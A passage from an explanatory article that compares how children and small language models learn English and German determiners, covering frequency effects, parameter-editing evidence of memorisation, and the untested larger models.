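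La Fiandra and colleagues asked which determiner children and a language model use first. The four children in the study started with "a" and often left determiners out. Pythia-70m, a small model with copies saved throughout its training, started with "the" and never left one out. By the end, both the children and the model used the two determiners about equally often. The researchers suggest that the model was following word frequency, since "the" is about twice as common as "a" in English, while young children may not yet grasp that "the" picks out one particular thing.

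That contrast is weaker than it looks. At the first stage the researchers measured, the model repeated the mother's line and then wrote strings like "and the, and the the the". It had learned only that "the" is a common word, not how to use a determiner. The researchers also acknowledge that always taking the model's most probable next word may exaggerate small preferences.

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about what models learn about articles in German. They tested six models, with up to 3.2 billion parameters, on "der", "die", "das" and their other forms, which depend on the noun's gender and its role in the sentence (its case). For a pair of gender and case combinations, such as masculine and feminine subjects, they worked out which parameters would have to change for a model to swap "der" and "die", made that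 change, and checked its effect on other combinations. If the model stored gender and case as general rules, a change aimed at subjects should leave the other combinations unaffected, but it often altered them too. Changes aimed at different combinations also affected many of the same parameters.

Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. The changes may instead affect a late step that writes out the word "der", a step that a rule-following model would also need. The study concerns forms that are right or wrong, so it doesn't bear on the choice between "the" and "a" in conversation.

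### Untested models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to Vázquez Martínez and Yang or a replication of their work. They have released their code and results, so others could rerun the tests with a different benchmark or score every GPT-BERT model both ways.

The largest model Vázquez Martínez and Yang tested has 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. One run through all 45 models took about 14 days, so they left out models with a billion parameters or more. The finding that models fall short of two-year-olds therefore applies to small models, most of them trained on limited input meant to resemble a child's. Size alone may not be enough to match two-year-olds, since roberta-large has nearly three times as many parameters as roberta-base but did worse on the functional test, with a TPR of 0.270. Vázquez Martínez and Yang expect chat-trained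 models to need separate study, because training for conversation could affect how they respond to a transcript with a gap in it.
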